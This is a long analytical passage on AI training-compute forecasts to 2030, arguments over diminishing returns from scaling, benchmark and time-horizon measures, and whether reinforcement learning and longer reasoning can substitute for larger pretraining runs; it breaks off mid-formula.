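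Astra's chip count also shows that little of the growth has come from spending more on a single run. Its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs cost $5.5 billion at Nesov's price of about $55,000 each, including the site. The 100,000 H100s that he thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 cost $4 to 5 billion. Over the same period OpenAI's total capacity grew much faster, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, by Epoch AI's estimate. On these figures, GPT-4.5 needed about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, while Astra's GPUs, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, made up 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025.

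That leaves OpenAI plenty of room for a larger run, but it also suggests that the company had more attractive uses for most of its new chips. How OpenAI uses the planned 400,000 GPUs should show whether the spare capacity or the other uses matter more. A three-month run on all of them with 8-bit numbers would reach about 6e27 FLOP and require around $22 billion of equipment, though Huang did not say that OpenAI would use them for one run.

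### The record compared with the forecast

The forecast's trend line starts from 5e25 FLOP in August 2024 and rises fourfold a year. By early December 2026, about 2.3 years later, it reaches

5e25 × 4^2.3 ≈ 1.2e27

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Trend line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1e26 to 6e26 | 1.0e26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2e26 to 6e26 | 1.0e26 |
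| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 1.7e26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 1.9e26 |
| Mythos 5 | by mid-2026 | 1.3e27 | 7e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9e26 | 8.5e26 |

The largest training runs have so far kept up with the forecast. They were well above its trend line in early 2025, and estimates put them only slightly above it by September 2026. The errors in these estimates are larger than the remaining gap, so the largest runs could now be slightly above or slightly below the line.

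The growth rate is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the starting point. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from the 5e25 FLOP runs of mid-2024 to Astra. The rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra is threefold, because the largest runs grew slowly between early 2023 and mid-2024. From Grok 4 to Astra the rate is only 1.7-fold, although Nesov's figure for Mythos 5 would imply much faster growth over the past year. Epoch AI still gives a rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, but a slowdown in the last year or so would barely change that long-run average.

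A run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 does not require fivefold growth. From 1e27 in early 2026, threefold growth a year is enough:

(2e29 / 1e27)^(1/4.8) ≈ 3.0

With less time left, the largest training runs would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from Astra in September 2026 to reach the forecast 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If they instead keep growing threefold a year, the average since GPT-4, they will reach about 1e29 FLOP by then, half the forecast.

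### What the forecasters expect for 2030

Nesov's 2025 forecast is usually read as a rival to Epoch AI's, and its title encourages that. But its path reaches 5e28 FLOP in 2028, before growth drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Two years at the lower rate give

5e28 × 1.4^2 ≈ 1e29

This is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP, and it matches the figure of about 1e29 in Epoch AI's 2025 report. Up to 2028, Nesov's forecast was the higher of the two. He expected 5e28 FLOP in 2028, while the fourfold trend gives 1.3e28 in August of that year. He also calculated that the Stargate site would have enough chips in 2026 for runs of 4e27 FLOP, about four times what Astra seems to have used.

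He now expects the growth to come later. Around the end of 2025, he expected training systems to reach 2 GW in 2028, rather than the 5 GW implied by the earlier trend, and developers to reach the trend's 2028 level by 2030. His 2026 post gives 6e27 FLOP for a model released in 2027, 2e28 for 2028, 8e28 for 2029, 1e29 for 2030 and 2.2e29 for 2031. This is threefold growth per year from 2026 to 2030. His new figures are slightly above Epoch AI's trend line until 2029.

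Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts a developer's total compute, which has to be converted into the size of a single training run. OpenAI's path from $15 billion in mid-2025 to $1 trillion around 2035 averages 1.5-fold growth a year. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, capacity grows 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Astra, the largest run would reach about 2e28 FLOP in 2030 if it kept using the same share of the developer's chips. The model's actual result would be somewhat higher, because growth slows gradually and is therefore faster than average before 2030. Developers could also triple the share, which would give about 6e28 FLOP.

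Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of scenarios for spending. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, so developers finish the clusters they have started and spending on one cluster levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. The 2024 forecast has a $200 billion cluster completing 2e29 FLOP in three months. At the same prices, a $30 billion cluster would complete 3e28 FLOP in that time, and a $1 trillion cluster would complete 1e30.

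| Forecast | Main assumptions | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | First run of 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend, 2024 | fourfold growth a year from 5e25 | 2e29 | 2030 |
| Epoch AI's aggressive scenario | $1 trillion cluster in 2030 | 1e30 | 2029 |
| Epoch AI's conservative scenario | $30 billion cluster in 2030, then only cheaper chips | 3e28 | about 2036 |
| Lead-time model, converted | capacity grows 2.1-fold a year, constant share for the largest run | 2e28 | about 2034 |
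| Nesov, 2025 | 3.55-fold growth to 2028, then 1.4-fold; 16-bit numbers | 1e29 | 2032 |
| Nesov, 2026 | 7 GW for three months in 2030; 8-bit numbers | 1e29 | 2031 |

The dates for the conservative scenario, the lead-time model and Nesov's 2025 forecast are extrapolations at the growth rates shown. The conservative scenario includes 1.4-fold growth from cheaper chips.

### Differences about 2030 and about later years

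Epoch AI's and Nesov's forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of two mostly because they define the run differently. Nesov's 2025 forecast counts 16-bit operations. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI assumed, the same chips would complete about 2e29 FLOP. His 2026 forecast already uses 8-bit numbers but stops the run after three months. The same 7 GW of chips would complete 2e29 FLOP in 2030 if they ran for five and a half to six months, and Epoch AI's power estimate allowed for seven months.

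The forecasts differ on how a developer would get there. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that the company with the most power would have about 10 GW in 2030 and use 8 GW of it for training. Nesov assumes that a leading company will have 28 GW at the end of 2029 and 40 GW a year later, and use about a quarter for pretraining. OpenAI seems to have used a share much closer to Nesov's for Astra. But 40 GW is a lot to expect of one company, since all US data centres together had that much in 2024. If the company ends up with half as much, the run will have to be smaller or longer.

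The main disagreement about 2030 is between these forecasts and the two near 2e28 or 3e28 FLOP. The conservative scenario requires spending on individual clusters to level off soon, because 400,000 Blackwell GPUs already cost about three-quarters of its $30 billion limit. The lead-time model's spending forecast has looked too low so far, since OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute budget in 2026. Its forecast for training runs could still hold if developers keep using most of their new chips for experiments and customers, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.5 and Astra. On present evidence, the largest run in 2030 seems more likely to be around 1e29 FLOP than 2e28 or 1e30, though a developer could readily reach 2e29 by running its chips for half a year.

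Epoch AI's and Nesov's forecasts differ more after 2030. Both include a slowdown, but in Epoch AI's median scenario it starts two years later than in Nesov's 2025 forecast and is milder. Shortages of power and chips limit spending growth to 20 per cent a year in Epoch AI's scenario. Chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, so training compute grows about 1.7-fold annually, from 2e29 FLOP in 2030 to about 3e30 in 2035. Nesov's 1.4-fold annual growth gives 5e29 in 2035, a sixth as much. Another five years of fourfold annual growth would give 2e32, but neither Epoch AI nor Nesov expects that unless AI has by then transformed the economy that pays for training.

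## How much capability does each further tenfold increase in compute buy?

A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 220 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. By the usual scaling laws, the model would be only slightly better at predicting text, so some critics conclude that the run would waste money. The main reply is that slight improvements in prediction have already brought large changes in what models can do.

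### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord bases his version of the criticism on the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020. In that law, the average prediction error L falls as a small power of training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the error takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

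times as much compute. OpenAI's graph of the law looks impressive, Ord argues, because both axes are logarithmic and the scales make the line run from corner to corner. Along that line the error falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy means one divided by the error, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grew that fast. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result, but in Ord's view they leave the exponent as bad as before.

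Paradoxically, AI improved enormously over the same years. Ord's explanation is that training runs were once so cheap that developers could make them thousands of times larger, and that AI able to do much of the world's work would be worth building even very inefficiently. Developers have less room to scale up now that the equipment for one run costs billions of dollars.

How bad the returns look depends on what counts as error. The 2020 law does not separate out the floor, the error that no model could remove. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a later formula, based on the Chinchilla law, that does:

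L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The table applies it to four sizes of training run. The results show the shape of the curve, not the measured error of these models, which were trained with different data and methods.

| Run | Compute, FLOP | Total error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2e21 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9e26 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 2e29 | 1.73 | 0.03 |

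Each tenfold increase now removes 30 per cent of the avoidable error, and halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million. The total error still falls little, because most of what remains is the floor. The 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 lowers the error by 0.41, and another 10,000-fold increase, to 2e29 FLOP, lowers it by 0.10, from 1.83 to 1.73. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16 per cent at the higher error and 18 per cent at the lower. So if prediction error were the right measure, Epoch AI's suggestion that 2e29 FLOP could bring another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be about four times too optimistic.

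### Does prediction error track useful ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that how well a model predicts the next word is the wrong measure, because users care far more about new abilities. No law predicts when those appear or whether they will keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If so, adding data stops helping once the data covers all the tasks it ever will. They pointed out that the speeds of computer processors and passenger aircraft had also grown steadily until companies decided that further increases were not worth the cost, and that the trend lines had shown no sign of this beforehand. They thought AI might have a couple more orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would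 lead to artificial general intelligence.

Later that year, when much of the industry began to say that scaling was over, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, called it premature to declare model scaling dead. Developers had reportedly trained larger models without releasing them, but technical failures could explain this just as well as weak results. Nobody had shown that developers had tried the obvious remaining ideas, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts, and failed. The essay also noted that Sutskever, who had promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money, now ran a start-up with much less capital and had a reason to promote something else. The two essays are consistent, since both treat the future of scaling as unpredictable, but for the same reason neither gives a developer much help in deciding whether to pay for a larger run.

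The best evidence so far on how error relates to ability is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the error of the company's models after pretraining, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. By Ord's exponent, reducing error from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take 37 times as much of it. Better methods certainly contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, but it shows how much ability can change with a fall in error that looks trivial on the curve.

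Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. He expects further transformative abilities at an error of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument, though Pachocki is much more confident that new abilities will keep coming. He also expects smaller reductions in error to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. In that case, the table above would give little reason for pessimism, but OpenAI does not know where the floor is for its data.

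OpenAI's figures also show that ability can improve a great deal while error barely changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5.2 is 27 points ahead of GPT-4, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and GPT-5. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came after pretraining.

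In 2026 the opposite happened. The error fell seven times as fast, while ECI stayed on its existing trend. METR hypothesizes that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan adds Anthropic's own error curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and says that the error measure can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

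The sudden fall in 2026 counts against the claim that pretraining has hit a wall, as Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is less clear how much of the fall came from larger runs. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and gives automated research a smaller part. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a plausible account in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of new chips at nearly the same time. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons across that change but would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

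### Will developers with small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues take the flattening curve as given and ask what it does to a leader's advantage. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on each new model with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year. In their model, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. With $1,000 buying 1e20 FLOP at the start, the difference between their errors after t years is

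gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap widens to about 0.20 in a little over three years and then shrinks, because both developers approach the same floor and the large one gets there first. After ten years the large developer spends more than $300 million on a model and leads by only 0.09.

The most important assumption is that both models learn one fixed task, predicting text from an unchanging distribution. There is only so much to learn about such a task, so the slower learner eventually catches up. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break this assumption, because they change what a model learns and can take it beyond human text. Most recent progress has come from these methods, so the analysis describes the AI industry of 2023 better than that of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues also expect small differences in error to matter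 in competitive settings, as small differences in speed do in a race.

It also assumes the small developer gets every algorithmic improvement immediately and for free, although leading companies now keep most of their methods secret. With an exponent of 0.057, from OpenAI's older work, the gap keeps widening for about ten years instead of three.

Even the remaining lead is larger than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues consider an ideal observer who can see the probability each model gives to every token. They calculate that, to tell which model predicts better with a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, this observer needs 2.65 tokens divided by the gap. A gap of 0.09 therefore takes about 30 tokens, a sentence or two. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best available.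 When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap stayed constant or widened, but they call those data inconclusive.

If the argument is right, a 2e29 FLOP run could still produce the best model in the world, but its owner would have less time to earn back the cost before cheaper models came close. The argument is therefore an objection to paying for the run.

### Why test scores flatten

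Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The estimate is based on an S-shaped curve anchored on two models, Llama 3 70B at about 1e24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 1e25. The curve levels off near 95 per cent. Shukla treats a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and concludes that scale alone will not reach it.

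The headline figure is an average over the flat end of the curve. By Shukla's numbers, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 1e25 FLOP, 3 points at 1e26 and less than 1 point beyond 1e27. The curve also reaches 90 per cent at about 1e25 FLOP, the compute assigned to Claude 4.1, so by this standard general intelligence had already been achieved. Shukla also applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, but that is the Chinchilla exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about half as large.

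A more basic problem is that no score can exceed 100 per cent, so every test shows falling returns once models do well on it. Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and that its chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability starts level with the difficulty and rises one unit at a time, the score goes from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95 and 98. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability rises steadily. Shukla's curve does not show whether scores flatten for this reason or because ability has reached a real limit, since an S-shaped curve flattens by construction.

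Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to combine tests of different difficulty, so that the results depend more on harder questions as models master the easier ones. One of its indices combines several mathematics tests, from school competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Progress on that index sped up after 2024, whereas a curve like Shukla's would have predicted that it would nearly stop.

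Small gains near the top of a test can also have large practical effects. If a job takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability r, it completes the whole job with probability r^n. A model that is 99 per cent reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, and raising its reliability to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one point, even though it could handle jobs ten times as long. In real work a mistake need not ruin the job, since a model can notice and correct it, but the example shows why critics and supporters can disagree about the size of the same improvement.

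### Task length and value

METR comes closer to measuring this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Time horizons have risen with no apparent plateau. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the error bars on the latest figures are very wide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

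The exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) replaced part of its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, makes the stronger objection that METR's time-horizon measure covers only software tasks and counts a model as capable if it succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for most work. The horizon at 80 per cent success follows a similar curve but is much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that models complete in real research are much shorter than the benchmark suggests,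 and at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

METR's November tests also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's study of acceleration gives similar grounds for caution. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, all of them weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Critics who expected a general plateau were wrong, but a good deal of evidence supports those who doubted that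 progress on tests would carry over to all kinds of work.

Ord allows that revenue may rise faster than test scores, in which case a developer could rationally keep buying expensive improvements. Revenue did rise faster for much of 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August, while the best ECI score rose from 155 to 162. Some of the revenue growth came from companies finding uses for abilities that models already had, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn. Still, customers evidently paid far more for moderately better models, and the case for a larger run depends on their willingness to do so.

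### How much of the improvement came from compute?

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By mid-August 2026 the record was 162.5, set in June by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That was two points below the trend line, within the expected range. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

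That division assumes that training compute caused all of the gain. But before reasoning models arrived, ECI rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same calculation gives 9 points per tenfold increase. Something other than the size of training runs must account for the difference. Developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Marcus gives much of the credit to software tools that run and check a model's code. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models.

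Any quantity that grew at a steady rate over these years would match the rise in ECI about as well as training compute does. A better test is to look at cases where compute and capability did not rise together. For example, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI uses such differences to estimate how much of the gain came from compute and how much from better software, but it has only rough estimates of the compute for most leading models.

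Within each family of Meta's Llama models, by contrast, compute changes while almost everything else stays the same. Meta trained the models in a family on roughly the same number of tokens, so training compute is nearly proportional to the number of parameters. Their ECI scores therefore give a rough estimate of how much capability increases with compute alone.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
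|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10-fold | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8-fold | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8-fold | 3.5 | 5 |

Returns fall as the models get better, as the critics would expect. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap, and the last figure could easily be twice as high or close to zero. GPT-4.5 used 10 to 30 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher, which is 8 to 11 points per tenfold increase, though better methods explain part of the gain.

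A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 220 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, or 2.35 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds 5 to 11 points, the extra compute would add 12 to 26 points, as much as the best models now gain from all causes in ten months to two years. This estimate extrapolates from Llama 3.1 405B to a run more than 5,000 times as large, and the true figure would be lower if returns keep falling. It could be higher if reinforcement learning works better on larger pretrained models, which the Llama comparison does not test.

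## Can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning replace larger pretraining runs?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Since then the highest score on the ECI has risen 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI notes that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on hard science and mathematics questions without much more training compute.

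If so little extra training can achieve so much, developers might not need larger pretraining runs. They could instead train an existing model further on tasks with checkable answers and let it reason for longer. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says OpenAI did this for 18 months, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Nesov thinks o3 very likely had a newer base, GPT-4.1, in which case some of the progress came from pretraining.

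The gap between 14 and 6 points probably overstates what reasoning adds. Developers have turned their best pretrained models into reasoning models, so the slower, non-reasoning group increasingly consists of models not intended to be the world's best.

### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning alone to produce a first version called R1-Zero. Each training step has five parts:

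1. The training program picks 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first.
3. A checking program rewards answers that have the right result, or code that passes a set of tests. It also rewards the correct format.
4. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

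The comparison in the fourth part gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so rare successes have a strong effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

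DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, generating 5.3 million answers to about 208,000 questions. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning, but its answers grew steadily longer during training and began to include checks and alternative approaches. R1, the version meant for users, went through further training stages, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

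Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP, a fifth as much as pretraining, and cost about $1 million, assuming the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figures imply much less for R1-Zero. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the model generated at most 210 billion tokens. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is at most 6e22 FLOP, or 2 per cent of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 3.75 per cent, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. This is compatible with the 2 per cent figure, because chips complete fewer FLOP per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

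### Trading tokens for accuracy

An answer with 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 times as much, but the extra tokens let the model work in smaller steps and correct mistakes before answering. Toby Ord calculates from OpenAI's charts that 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase in this middle range. A developer can also run a model several times and take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

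A steady rise of this kind does not prove that the model reasons well. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord notes that simply making more attempts can produce a similar curve. He guesses that o1 does better than such brute force, but OpenAI's charts do not show by how much.

### Does the training create new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. The researchers compared pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k.

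The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them on every benchmark when given more attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the crossover at between 8 and 400 attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, further training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell. Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' advantage. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved in one test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

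A simple example shows how a model can improve and lose ground at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises A to 90 per cent but makes the unusual approach that B needs so unlikely that the model never solves it. Average accuracy rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a chance of

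1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92 per cent

of solving B, while the trained model can only solve A.

Nesov's concern that the pretrained model limits what reinforcement learning can add rests partly on the Tsinghua study. He notes that the point where the two curves cross hardly changed between versions of the algorithm and came earlier with more training. The base model's score at that point might therefore cap even a much more heavily trained version. Raising the cap would require a better pretrained model, so the Tsinghua result is an argument for larger pretraining runs and suggests that progress would slow if developers could not afford them.

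But pass@k understates the value of making existing abilities reliable. Users want the right answer on the first attempt, and often can't tell which of 400 answers is right. In a ten-step task, a trained model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would succeed in about 60 per cent of attempts, while a base model that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once. Yue and colleagues tested mostly self-contained problems, and they say reinforcement learning might still produce new abilities through longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction.

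### Replies to the Tsinghua study

Later experiments have confirmed the basic result but found exceptions to it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the zero-advantage problem, in which a model learns nothing from the questions it always fails, even though those are the ones that could extend its abilities.

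To remedy this, they found questions at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models'. The result shows that a few outside solutions can help a lot, but not that reinforcement learning can produce this gain alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, though it could use human experts or a larger model of its own.

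In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 1,024 attempts. They also found that the most common result, especially in mathematics, was better first attempts and lower coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once). But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

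Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the models used. After training, 12.7 per cent of answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster binary search. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems, because an approach that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be absent from all 16 answers in 44 per cent of cases. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that a model can gain coverage just by using its rarer strategies more often.

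Meta reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning steadily improved both pass@1 and pass@16 for its Muse Spark model. However, it measured this on the training data, and 16 attempts is fewer than the base model usually needed to overtake the trained model in the Tsinghua study. No public experiment has settled whether reinforcement learning extends a frontier model's abilities. Experiments on small models suggest that it mostly makes existing abilities reliable and occasionally extends them.

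The gains also don't always carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

### How fast the returns fall

Even if reinforcement learning can add new abilities, it may need too much compute to replace pretraining. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, one for training and one for inference. On a logarithmic compute scale, accuracy rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference. Raising the AIME score from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, or 100 times as much inference compute. A later chart that includes o3 fits this pattern, since accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement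 learning compute increases 10,000-fold.

By two published estimates, matching the 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord concludes from his rule that it would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. One reason for the poor returns is that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right.

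The early gains from reinforcement learning required little extra compute because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers could make perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains required much more total compute.

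His rule comes from a few OpenAI charts, mostly for one mathematics test, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. Epoch AI replied that the data are limited and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues provide better data, though for smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

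R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

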